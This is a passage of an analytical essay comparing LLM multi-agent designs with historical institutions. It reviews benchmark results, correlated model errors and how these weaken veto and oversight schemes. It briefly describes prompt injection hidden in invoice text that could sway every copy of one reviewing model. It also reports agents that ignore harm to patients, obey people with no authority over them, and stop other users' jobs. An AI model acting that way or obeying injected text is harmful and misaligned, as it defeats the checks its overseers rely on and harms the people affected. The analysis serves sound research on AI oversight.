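| United States | 37.9% | 51.5% | 15.7% |
| Edo Japan | 42.6% | 47.8% | 16.7% |
| Athens | 42.5% | 49.8% | 15.9% |

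The gap between the best and worst institutions was about 12 points on MiniMax, 8 on Kimi and 10 on Gemini. Fei and colleagues suggest that on hard tasks, difficulty matters more than structure.

An institution's rank on PinchBench did not predict its rank on the longer tasks. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order, was about 0.05 on MiniMax, 0.08 on Gemini and −0.10 on Kimi. A developer who chose the Tang system for MiniMax because it scored 88.2% on PinchBench would have had a system that did no better than a single agent on the longer tasks.

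Kimi had the lowest average of the three models on PinchBench and the highest on ClaweBench. Fei and colleagues infer that PinchBench measures how fluently a model uses tools, while ClaweBench measures how well it reasons over many steps. Kimi's independent PinchBench average of 80.1% casts doubt on this explanation, because it suggests that Kimi is not generally poor at the benchmark.

The gate loop also seems to have mostly gone away on ClaweBench. The Tang system scored 49.5% there with Kimi, which it couldn't have done if 78% of its tasks had got stuck and earned nothing, as on PinchBench. This is an inference, because stuck tasks may have earned partial credit and Fei and colleagues give step counts only for PinchBench. If it is right, Kimi could satisfy the Chancellery on ClaweBench's longer tasks but not on PinchBench's shorter ones. That would count against the view that loops happen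 when a model isn't capable enough for the gate, and it would be another reason to suspect a problem with how the PinchBench tasks reached Kimi.

### A pattern the paper passes over

The ranking of institutions carried over between models in some cases but not in others. On ClaweBench, the rankings with MiniMax and Gemini were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.97, and Kimi's ranking agreed moderately with both, at about 0.4. On PinchBench, the correlation between MiniMax and Gemini was only 0.05. Fei and colleagues conclude that rankings don't carry over from one model to another, and say that a different institution won in every combination of model and benchmark, but Qin-Han won twice on ClaweBench.

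On ClaweBench, the plain multi-agent pipelines did best. The Qin-Han, Soviet and Mongol systems took the top three places on both MiniMax and Gemini, and beat the single agent on all three models. In a random order, those three would take the top three places on any one model once in 56 times. The autonomous cluster scored below average on every model. These results don't fit the paper's suggestion that autonomy helps with complex tasks, since the Edo system gives its units more autonomy than any of the pipelines.

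The Qin-Han system, a line of five agents with an observer, was the most dependable. It finished in the top three in all six rankings and was the only system to beat the single agent in every one. If the rankings were random, there would be about a 2% chance that at least one of the eight systems would finish in the top three all six times. On ClaweBench, it beat the single agent by 4.8 points with MiniMax, 7.7 with Kimi and 5.4 with Gemini.

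The pipelines also allow a rough check of the hypothesis that longer chains of offices give better results, because the Qin-Han system has five stages, the Soviet system six and the Mongol system seven. The Mongol system scored lower than the Qin-Han system in five of the six comparisons, so adding offices beyond five stages mostly seems to have lowered scores. The exception was PinchBench on Kimi, where most of the scores are suspect.

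These patterns were found by looking back at existing results, so they need a new test before anyone relies on them. They are also less exciting than the headline findings, because a designer could come up with a short line of agents and an observer without knowing anything about the Qin.

### How much of this is luck?

A single run can be misleading, because a model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *OpenClaw-Skill* lists both the best and the average PinchBench score for several models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a best score of 93.3% and an average of 81.6%, while MiMo-V2-Flash had a best of 88.8% and an average of 69.7%. Some models are steadier, such as Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose best score in Kilo's official runs was only 0.7 points above its average.

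If a system's true average is 60% and luck affects each task separately, its score on the benchmark's 23 tasks will have a standard deviation of at most about 10 points. Two runs of the same system could easily differ by 10 or 15 points, so the Tang system's 4.5-point lead over Edo on MiniMax doesn't show that it is better. Such luck can't explain the Tang system's 57-point lead over the single agent, but a fault that affected many tasks at once could.

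The standard deviation on ClaweBench is at most about 5 points. At that level, eight runs of one system would typically spread over about 14 points, more than any of the gaps that Fei and colleagues found. The true figure is probably lower, since some tasks are so easy that every run succeeds and others so hard that every run fails. The close agreement between MiniMax and Gemini also suggests that the differences weren't just luck. Still, repeating each combination three or four times would have been much more informative than adding another dynasty.

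### Did topology make the difference?

Fei and colleagues describe topology as one of the main causes of the differences in performance, but the prompts and the number of agents changed along with it. With Kimi on PinchBench, the Mongol system scored highest, at 67.3%, and the Soviet system lowest, at 8.7%, although both are pipelines without gates. The Mongol system has six agents and the Soviet system has five. The extra stage might account for some of the 58.6-point gap, but so could luck or a prompt that happened to make Kimi save its work to a file.

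The paper provides good evidence that replacing one complete specification with another can change results a great deal, at least on PinchBench. It doesn't show which part of the specification matters, so a designer can't tell from it whether to copy the Tang system's veto, its ministries or the wording of its prompts.

### Should the structure change during a task?

Fei and colleagues mention two limits of their experiment. First, they tested three commercial models, so they can't say whether the results hold for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They overlook Kimi K2.5, which *OpenClaw-Skill* lists as open-weight. Second, their institutions stay fixed, while real ones changed over time.

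They therefore propose a "meta-governance" layer, which would choose or change the structure while a task is running, based on signals such as how complex the task seems, how often the gates approve work and how many steps remain. In the Kimi loop, for instance, it could send the task to a plain pipeline after three rejections in a row.

Stopping a loop like that is clearly sensible, though a fixed limit on rejections would mostly be enough. The case for choosing among whole institutions is weaker. On PinchBench, picking the best institution for each model would give an average of 81.1%, compared with 61.2% for always using Edo, but much of that gain comes from the doubtful Kimi results. On ClaweBench, the same approach would give 43.6%, compared with 43.4% for always using Qin-Han. Choosing for each task might gain more, but the layer would have to predict the best institution before seeing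 the result, and the experiment doesn't show how it could.

The authors also want to add modern organisations to the comparison and find a principled way to match structures to tasks and models.

### An independent test of Edict

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest thing to an independent check is *UniClawBench* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, July 2026). It used 400 tasks in English and Chinese to compare Edict, the open-source Tang court, with OpenClaw running a single agent. The tasks used live websites and real desktop software. For example, an agent might have to read a PDF, save its details in a reference manager, write a note in another program and take screenshots as proof. A second AI system graded the work against hidden criteria. On a sample of 50 runs, its pass-or-fail verdict matched the majority of three human experts 92% of the time.

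| Model | Single agent passed | Edict passed | Single agent's input tokens | Edict's input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.7% | 33.8% | 1.15 million | 1.68 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 0.78 million | 2.15 million |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.2% | 32.0% | 1.09 million | 2.53 million |

With all three models, Edict passed somewhat fewer tasks than the single agent and used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many input tokens. This is more convincing evidence about Tang-style courts than the PinchBench scores, because there were many more tasks, the models were newer and the single agent ran in a program that people use.

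Edict did better on partial credit, where it was only 1.4 to 3 points behind, because it often did most of a task but missed something. Chen and colleagues attribute these misses to coordination problems. Edict's dispatcher follows the ministries' progress through a status board and doesn't supervise them directly. If a ministry reports its status badly or loses part of its instructions, the task can stall. On long tasks, the dispatcher sometimes strayed from its role and did the ministries' work itself.

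The test may have been slightly unfair to Edict. Most tasks had a 30-minute limit, and a system that passes work between several agents is more likely to run out of time. The comparison also doesn't show whether Edict would have done better or worse without the Chancellery's veto.

Chen and colleagues also tested Nanobot, a much lighter agent program that keeps less of a task's history. It passed 29.0% of tasks with GPT-5.4, 38.5% with Opus 4.8 and 27.8% with Kimi K2.6, fewer than Edict each time. If Nanobot had been the baseline, a Tang court would have appeared to improve performance with every model.

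## How do language-model agents differ from officials and citizens?

In the Tang court, the reviewer was a different man from the drafter, with his own teachers, friends, salary and hopes of promotion. A chart of who reviewed whom leaves this out. An agent system can copy the whole chart without having any of these enabling conditions, so each one needs to be checked separately.

### Do agents make different mistakes?

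Review and voting both rely on people making different mistakes. Officials' mistakes always overlapped to some extent, since many of them had studied the same classics and shared the prejudices of their class, but agents' mistakes seem to overlap much more.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how hundreds of models answered the same multiple-choice questions. Good models agree on most of the right answers anyway, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

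Random guessing is a low standard of comparison, because exam writers make some wrong options tempting and people fall for them too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) collected forecasts on 568 questions from a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini model. Their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for the effective number of voters, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The human range comes from earlier research, though, and some of the models' correlation comes from the events themselves, since a surprising result makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

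A fair measure of how similar two models are has to account for their accuracy. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. If their results actually match on 94%, their agreement is two thirds of the way from chance to perfect ((0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for the probability each model gives each option.

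Two 2025 studies found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. In one of them, Kim, Garg and colleagues estimate that, on the smaller leaderboard, two models of average accuracy give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. This is awkward for designers, who will usually want the strongest models in every office. Today's models are much stronger than those studied, and the trend may or may not hold for them.

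### Does a reviewer from another company help?

CivAgent assigns drafting and reviewing to models from different companies. This probably reduces shared errors, but less than one might expect. *Unanimously Bullish* notes that models can share errors through common training data, architectures, alignment training or prompts, and using different developers changes only some of these. In the data of Kim, Garg and colleagues, having the same developer raised agreement on shared errors by only 2 to 7 percentage points, and most of the agreement remained when the models came from different companies.

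*Hidden Clones* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. By one measure, all 17 together were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

Suppose a Chancellery's planner gets 10% of tasks wrong, and its reviewer would get 10% wrong too. Suppose the reviewer also approves a faulty plan whenever it would have made a mistake on that task itself. If *p* is the error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, both go wrong on a fraction *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*) of tasks.

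| Reviewer | Correlation | Both wrong | Faulty plans caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 0.67 | 7.0% | 30% |
| Different family | 0.53 | 5.8% | 42% |
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% | 90% |

The table suggests that using a reviewer from a different model family recovers only a small part of what is lost when the reviewer isn't independent of the planner. A real reviewer may do better than this, because checking a plan is often easier than writing one, and a reviewer that would have made a different mistake may still object to the planner's.

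The company that made a model is also a poor guide to the errors it will make. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a test in which an auditor from Google's Gemma family checked the work of Alibaba's Qwen models. The auditor was expected to share fewer of their errors, but it didn't. Pairing a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with a decisive one helped more, in either order. The second stage improved accuracy by 10 points where its errors overlapped least with those of the judge it replaced, and by 3 points where they overlapped most. This pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from just six arrangements.

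A designer should therefore measure how much the models' errors overlap on the actual task. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats each model's errors as the result of a factor common to all models plus noise specific to that model. A weaker model that depends less on the common factor can be a better partner than the second-best model. In the example above, a reviewer that gets 20% of tasks wrong, but whose errors correlate at only 0.2 with the planner's, would catch 56% of the faulty plans, though it might also reject more good ones.

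Votes among language models can also suffer from correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, fewer than the best single model (90.5%). When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Correlation may not fully explain the result, because a vote that counts weak and strong models equally can do worse than the best model even when their errors are independent.

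Someone whom one Greek city or German prince turned away could try the next, but an appeal from one language model to another will probably get the same answer quite often. In a simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got no interview anywhere. With the models, about 20% got none, though some of them were presumably poor candidates.

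Giving the reviewer its own sources, as with the three key-holders of the treasury chest, may help more than changing its maker.

### What is left of a veto without interests?

James Madison wrote in 1788, in defence of the United States constitution, that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." On this theory, a legislature resists a president partly because its members want to keep their own power. An agent playing the legislature has no power it wants to keep, and it won't lose an election for approving a bad plan or be promoted for blocking one.

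A reviewing agent that can stop the work provides only a second reading. That can be worth having, but a balance of power would need people who care about the outcome, such as a bank's compliance staff.

Several old problems disappear because agents lack the private interests of officials. A treasurer agent has no use for a bribe and can't become related to the accountant by marriage. Agents also don't buy their posts or veto plans just to embarrass a rival. Designers adapting historical institutions for agents can therefore leave out safeguards against these problems, such as bonds and bans on private trade.

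Favouritism, however, can arise without a motive. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The judges may simply miss errors that they would have made themselves.

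Prompt injection can take the place of bribery. A supplier can't pay the accountant agent, but it can hide an instruction to approve an invoice in the invoice's text. Bribing three human key-holders meant paying each of them, but if the key-holders are copies of one model, the same hidden instruction may work on all three.

Conflicting interests return in full when agents have different owners, as with the assistants that stopped other users' jobs in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) compare this setting to a fishing harbour where a hundred boats set out and then hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety boats turn back, but the other ten return with a full catch, so fewer may turn back next time. Fines, reputations and shared norms restrain people in this position, and Bariach and Law argue that agents have nothing comparable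 yet. Training each agent to behave well would not be enough, because well-behaved agents could lose out to the rest.

This argument matters little for Edict, where one user runs the whole court. It matters more for open networks of agents, where owners could forfeit deposits as a penalty. Someone also has to establish whose agent did what, which is difficult when an agent can copy itself or vanish.

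### Local knowledge, memory and tenure

Wooldridge recalls in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* that the first researchers on multi-agent systems imagined a team of experts in different fields. The Athenian council was somewhat like this, but copies of one model all have the same expertise, whatever titles they hold.

Their common expertise is also likely to be weakest in odd local cases, where a satrap's knowledge was useful. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) points out that training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations, and that the model may give no sign when it is in one. For example, if one supplier always sends a second invoice that corrects the first, an experienced clerk knows this, but a model may assume the second invoice is a duplicate.

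Officials also learned on the job. A language model keeps nothing from one interaction to the next unless someone adds a memory component, which *An Interactive Multi-Agent System for Evaluation of New Product Concepts* (2026) describes as a remedy for a fundamental limitation. After a year of reviewing a planner's weekly reports, a human would know that the planner always leaves out the cost of contractors. An agent without memory would have no record of the earlier omissions.

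Athens replaced its councillors every year partly to stop them forming a lasting clique, and wiping an agent's memory does this more completely than selection by lot. But rotation also brought in people with fresh views, which replacing an agent with another copy of itself does not. Written notes can pass on what an agent learned, but they may also preserve the clique. An agent that reads in its predecessor's file that "the finance agent is reliable" may stop checking the totals. A designer could keep notes about the work, delete notes about colleagues, and then test whether the reviewer still catches planted mistakes after fifty tasks.

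To work with others, an agent also needs a sense of what they know. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models confuse what they know with what another agent knows. A coordinator that does this might leave a fact out of its instructions because the fact is in its own context. The evidence comes from models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

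### What do copying, restarting and inspection make cheap?

Unlike a person, software can be copied, reset and restored from a backup. Belrose (2026) uses this contrast in *AIs are not people* to argue that AI can never be conscious. The contrast has the same consequences for design whether or not AI can be conscious.

One difference is that a designer can test an agent thoroughly before appointing it. The designer can have a Chancellery agent review 200 old decrees, 40 of them with known faults, and then appoint it with no memory of the test. The designer can also repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes. The Tang could set a candidate an exam, but they couldn't test him in this way.

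A designer can also rerun a decision with one detail changed. If the accountant agent rejects an invoice, the company can submit the same invoice under another supplier's name and see whether the answer changes. One rerun proves little. La Malfa and colleagues note that models often give different answers to the same input, even on settings meant to prevent this. The company could usually afford twenty reruns.

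Complete inspection also becomes practical, because a model can read every message the agents write. The Persian king could send an inspector to only a few provinces. However, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models overrate the accuracy of weaker models, because they mark a wrong answer right when they would have made the same mistake. People therefore still need to check a sample of the inspecting model's verdicts.

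A very large jury of agents is cheap to run, but extra copies of one model add little to a vote. Restoring an agent from a backup does not undo its actions. If an agent serving as treasurer pays a supplier by mistake, the company can restore the agent to its state before the payment, but it still has to ask the supplier for the money back.

### Where agents behave like people

Most of the differences so far are arguments against copying institutions. But teams of agents also go wrong in ways that are common in offices.

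Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating only 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which to sacrifice.

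In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who had no contact with each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two weaker models.

The researchers attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. A single agent was more likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it sent sick patients home and try to fix it. Agents in teams kept to their own parts, and when they saw the problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the models, but shrank to 4 once the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and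 tried to fix it.

That fits the explanation well, but the Claude model that judged these behaviours from the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgements. It had to quote evidence for each one, which should limit the bias. In a second job, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the teams also did worse, by 3 to 17 points, but the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

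The human parallel is a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, in which students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Among those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the call ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. The causes may differ, though. People may fear looking foolish or assume that somebody else has already acted, while agents may stay within their tasks because they were trained to follow instructions closely. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within the task is often sensible, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work uninvited can also do damage.

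The results on remedies bear directly on the court designs. In several versions, a reviewer had to approve each coder's part before it counted as finished. Depending on the version, approval came from a separate reviewer, a fellow coder or the manager, and some were told to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these versions reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling every coder to feel responsible for safety or telling coders to report concerns to the manager. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document, which the manager wrote at the start, with a safety lead, one coder who had the job of making the whole system safe and the authority to change any file.

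The lead helped mainly by getting the program tested and fixed. The document had almost no effect on testing and seems to have made the agents more cautious in general. This lead had more power than the inspectors that designers usually copy, since a Tang inspector could accuse an official but not correct his decree.

These results come only from Claude models. They also depend on the researchers' choice of standard, which was the single agent's compromise between catching sepsis and staying within budget. A program that catches more sepsis isn't necessarily better, because one that treats everybody catches every case but ruins the budget. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, one of whom wanted to get round sanctions. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the Opus 4.1 team's ethics score above that of a single agent, but for most of the newer models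 the gap between team and single agent was smaller to begin with.

Studies of failed runs give a similar picture. Mert Cemri and colleagues, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), sorted failures into three groups. Some came from the system's design, as when an agent ignored its role or didn't know when to stop. Others came from agents working at cross purposes, for instance by withholding information, and the rest came from poor checking of the result. La Malfa and colleagues attributed 37% of failures to agents working at cross purposes, so well over half had other causes. Defining each agent's role more clearly might therefore prevent more failures than designing a better assembly.

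Another classification, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Sepsis teams shared a goal and still failed, so their failure was closest to miscoordination. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues spent weeks trying to make agents misbehave in a live laboratory. They found agents obeying people who had no authority over them, whereas most officials learn early whose orders to follow.

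### Are agents members of an organisation at all?

Variengien (2026), in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, suggests treating a whole group of AI copies that work together as we treat a firm, a state or a social movement. "An AI" can mean a set of model weights, one running copy or a persona such as Claude. It is unclear under any of these meanings who is acting when many copies work together, or who the other party would be if someone made a deal with them. If the whole group is treated as the agent, the author of the weekly report in a Tang-style system would be the court and not the Secretariat.

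This is a helpful way to describe what a group does, but it does not guarantee that a firm's internal checks will work inside the group. Variengien also thinks that much depends on which notion of self AIs adopt. If the planner and the reviewer came to regard themselves as one agent, assigning them separate powers might do little to keep power divided.

La Malfa and colleagues doubt that many of these systems deserve to be called multi-agent systems. Developers train models one at a time to answer users, then assign them roles in prompts and use a coordinating program to make them cooperate. The result is often just a vote among copies of the same model. They recommend training models together, so that they learn to cooperate and compete. They also complain that agents usually act in a fixed sequence or in simple parallel. That applies less to newer software such as the program used in the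 sepsis experiment, which let each agent respond to events as they arrived. Their point about training has held up better, since the sepsis teams failed at something that the same model managed alone.

Farrell and Shalizi compare models to markets and bureaucracies, which condense what many people know into a form that others can use. A model condenses text much as a price condenses facts about supply and demand. They think it is a mistake to see models as self-motivated agents in the making. On this view, the Chancellery agent is less like an official than like a summary of what people have written, some of it about officials. That would help to explain why agents share so many errors, because they draw on much the same summary. But the essay also describes models as producing text that loosely approximates human reasoning, which is too weak a description of agents that wrote a computer-checked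 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Farrell and Shalizi's argument about bureaucracy doesn't depend on that description. They hold that bureaucracies are frustrating partly because people make conflicting demands of them that can't be measured on a common scale, so no design is best. In the sepsis job, for example, no arrangement of nine agents could have met both goals, and somebody had to decide how many missed cases a given saving was worth. A veto or a vote can settle who makes that decision, but the goals will still conflict.

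They also describe how condensed information invites abuse. Grain merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into broad grades, and grain elevator owners mixed just enough good wheat into a poor batch to lift it into a better grade. A planner that revises a plan until it passes the Chancellery's checklist may do something similar unintentionally. The designer can check for this by having a person read some of the plans that passed only after several rejections.

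### Which mechanisms have what they need?

The table lists what the main mechanisms require and how far agents provide it. Unless otherwise noted, it assumes that one user or company runs the whole system.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Do agents meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | A reviewer who notices what the drafter missed and has a reason to object | Partly. Software can enforce the veto and a prompt can ask for objections, but copies share blind spots. Another company's model helps a little, and separate evidence probably helps more. |
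| Vote | Voters who are usually right and make different mistakes | Often not. Many models are accurate enough, but their errors overlap heavily, even across companies. |
| Inspection | Access to the work, and people who behave better because they fear being caught | Access, yes, and more than any ruler had. Fear, no, so inspection has to lead to repairs or replacement. |
| Rotation | Newcomers with a fresh view, and no chance for anyone to become entrenched | Half. A reset prevents entrenchment, but a new copy has the old copy's view. |
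| Reputation | A lasting identity, accurate records and something to lose | Partly. A designer can keep records and choose agents by them. Only an owner has anything to lose, and an owner may be able to relaunch a bad agent under a new name. |
| Local autonomy | Units that know something the centre doesn't, and results the centre can check | Only by design. An agent needs its own files, tools or contacts, and the task needs a reliable test of the result. |

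## Which inferences from history to agent design are unsound?

Designers can misread a historical institution before they write any prompts. CivAgent's articles are useful here because they state their reasoning, which lets others check it.

### Does a long life show that a design is good?

Venice chose its doge, or head of state, through alternating rounds of lots and votes, and the republic lasted about 1,100 years. *CivAgent Series (VII)*, which counts 11 rounds, infers that too many checks are better than too few, and explains that Venice's checks ruled out systemic corruption.

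Venice adopted its elaborate procedure for electing the doge in 1268, 571 years after the traditional date of its first doge, so the procedure can't explain how the republic survived until then. The republic's longevity may partly explain its rules instead, because a state that lasts a long time has more chances to add rules after something goes wrong. Venice created its Council of Ten, for example, after a failed coup in 1310. The checks didn't prevent corruption either. In the republic's last centuries, poor nobles known as *barnabotti* often sold their votes.

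Venice also had a lagoon that kept armies out, a strong navy and a profitable position in trade with the East. Its rival Genoa had similar trade but much less orderly politics, with repeated coups and periods of foreign rule. Yet the Genoese republic also lasted until 1797, when the French ended both republics. Venice's checks may well have made its politics calmer, but the comparison with Genoa gives little reason to think they made the republic last longer.

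A state can also last a long time by luck. If every state had a 50% chance of collapsing in any century, however it was organised, one in 2,048 (2¹¹) would last 1,100 years. Ancient Greece had about 1,000 city-states, and the rest of history had many more small states, so anyone who looks for a very old state will find one and can then credit its survival to whatever unusual feature it had.

CivAgent doesn't apply the standard of longevity consistently. By its own dates, the Shang theocracy lasted 554 years and the Tang dynasty 289, but it recommends theocracy almost only for emergencies. *CivAgent Series (III)* also presents the Song dynasty as a warning against too many checks, though the Song lasted 319 years, longer than the Tang.

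A state's longevity is weak evidence that its institutions would help agents get a particular task right, which is what most agent systems have to do, because a rich state can survive many mistakes. Longevity is more relevant to software that has to run for years. A state that lasts for centuries has been through plagues, wars and financial crises that nobody planned for, and a design with a fatal weakness would probably have failed in one of them.

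As a rough check, the table compares how long each of Fei and colleagues' seven institutions lasted with the average of its published scores across the three models.

| Institution | Dates used | Years | PinchBench | ClaweBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin-Han China | 221 BC–AD 220 | 440 | 58.3% | 43.4% |
| Tang China | 618–907 | 289 | 45.7% | 38.8% |
| Edo Japan | 1603–1868 | 265 | 61.2% | 35.7% |
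| United States | 1789–today | 237 | 35.7% | 35.0% |
| Athens | 508–322 BC | 186 | 46.4% | 36.1% |
| Mongol Empire | 1206–1368 | 162 | 57.6% | 40.6% |
| Soviet Union | 1922–1991 | 69 | 44.6% | 42.1% |

The rank correlation between how many years an institution lasted and its score is 0.39 on PinchBench and exactly 0 on ClaweBench. With only seven institutions, the correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be distinguishable from chance. This doesn't prove that longevity is irrelevant, because the scores are noisy and the dates are debatable, but it gives designers no reason to favour institutions that lasted longer.

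Venice could still help answer a narrower question, whether choosing electors by lot makes an election harder to buy. It should, just as choosing jurors by lot made Athenian juries harder to bribe. Historians could test this by comparing Venetian elections before and after 1268. A designer could draw each plan's reviewer at random from several different models and see whether this makes it harder for planners to tailor their plans to the reviewer.

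### Did the institution work as its chart suggests?

According to *CivAgent Series (III)*, Wei Zheng vetoed Emperor Taizong's edicts more than 200 times from his post in the Chancellery. The figure probably comes from the *Zhenguan zhengyao*, the historian Wu Jing's eighth-century collection of Taizong's conversations with his officials, in which Taizong thanks Wei for remonstrating with him on more than 200 matters. Remonstrating meant criticising or advising the emperor, usually in person or by letter, whereas vetoing meant sending back a document.

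Wu Jing places the remark before a promotion in 629, and Wei became head of the Chancellery only in 633. Wei had reviewing powers at times before that. Some of the stories give him the post of supervising secretary, and he refused to sign the conscription decree. But the remark about 200 matters doesn't describe them as vetoes. *魏鄭公諫錄*, Wang Fangqing's early collection of Wei's interventions, also presents them as admonitions and advice.

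In 628 Taizong decided to take an official's daughter as a consort. The decree had already gone out when Wei heard that she was engaged to another man and objected to the emperor. Several senior ministers wanted to go ahead because there was no clear proof of the engagement, but Taizong cancelled the decree and admitted fault. An approval gate could not have caught this mistake, because the decree had already passed and the crucial fact came from outside the court. To copy what Wei did, a designer would give an agent a source of information that the planner lacks and let it contact the user at any time, including after approval.

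Much also depended on the emperor. Early in his reign, Taizong gave an official a garden worth a million coins for arguing against an execution. When someone said that this was too much for an ordinary objection, he replied that nobody had objected before. By 638 the offices were the same, but Wei was telling Taizong that he now disliked criticism and accepted it only with an effort. The eighteenth-century historian Zhao Yi listed fifteen other people who criticised Taizong frankly, and gave most of the credit to the emperor for listening (Huang and Yu, 2023, *赵翼论"贞观中直谏者不止魏徵"*). Most Chinese emperors ignored such advisers or punished them, according to an article in the South China Morning Post.

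These stories may flatter both men. *Ordering Tang China*, a study of an anthology that Taizong's officials compiled for him, treats the anthology partly as a picture of how the court wanted to be seen. The same could be true of the conversations Wu Jing collected.

CivAgent's use of modern historians also needs checking. It cites a 1943 book by Chen Yinke for the view that the three departments, more than Taizong's own talent, ensured that even an emperor's mistakes were corrected. It also credits Chen with describing the departments as encoding, verifying and decoding information. The book's three parts cover the rise and fall of the ruling clans, political revolutions and factions, and the effect of foreign peoples on domestic politics (Chen and Moribe, 2022, *陳寅恪『唐代政治史述論稿』「上篇 統治階級之氏族及其升降」訳注稿（2）*). Chen wrote a separate book on the origins of Sui and Tang institutions, published by Academia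 Sinica. CivAgent gives no page numbers, and its vocabulary belongs to information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, five years after the cited book. Until someone finds the passages, readers should treat these ideas as CivAgent's own.

CivAgent justifies using a different model for each office by saying that the civil service examinations supplied the three departments with officials from different backgrounds. But Taizong had scholars produce standard editions of the Confucian classics and, later, official commentaries on them. According to *Ordering Tang China*, these became the textbooks for examination candidates. Studying the same texts seems more likely to make officials think alike. Using different models may still be a good idea, but the examinations are a poor argument for it.

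A designer could reply that a good plan is worth copying even if nobody ever followed it. In 627 Taizong said that the two departments existed to guard against each other's mistakes, and complained that officials let bad decisions through to spare a colleague's feelings. Software agents have no colleagues' feelings to spare, so they might carry out the plan better than the Tang did. This is a reasonable defence of the design, but a designer who makes it can't also cite the Tang's success as evidence, because that success came from a system in which officials often ignored the rules.

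Before borrowing a feature, a designer could write down the rule, an occasion when someone used it, what gave that person a reason to act, and the source. For the Chancellery, the conscription decree would be a good entry, but the 200 vetoes would not qualify.

### How much freedom does a translation leave?

Fei and colleagues model the Mongol Empire as a line of six agents with no review. *CivAgent Series (VII)* emphasises the *kurultai*, the council in which Mongol leaders chose a ruler and discussed major campaigns.

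Both the pipeline and the council have some basis in Mongol history. The army passed orders down through units of 10,000, 1,000, 100 and ten, which looks like a pipeline. The council met rarely and could be slow. After the Great Khan Ögedei died in 1241, it took more than four years to install a successor. The pipeline is therefore the better model of a campaign, while the council better fits a succession. A user with a task for some agents has no obvious reason to prefer one to the other.

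Using the pipeline rather than the council to represent the Mongols could easily have changed the result. With Kimi on PinchBench, the Mongol pipeline came first, far ahead of the Athenian voting system, but with the other two models Athens scored 9 to 12 points higher. With the council, the Mongols might have lost their only first place or done better on the other models, and people would have drawn a different lesson from the same empire.

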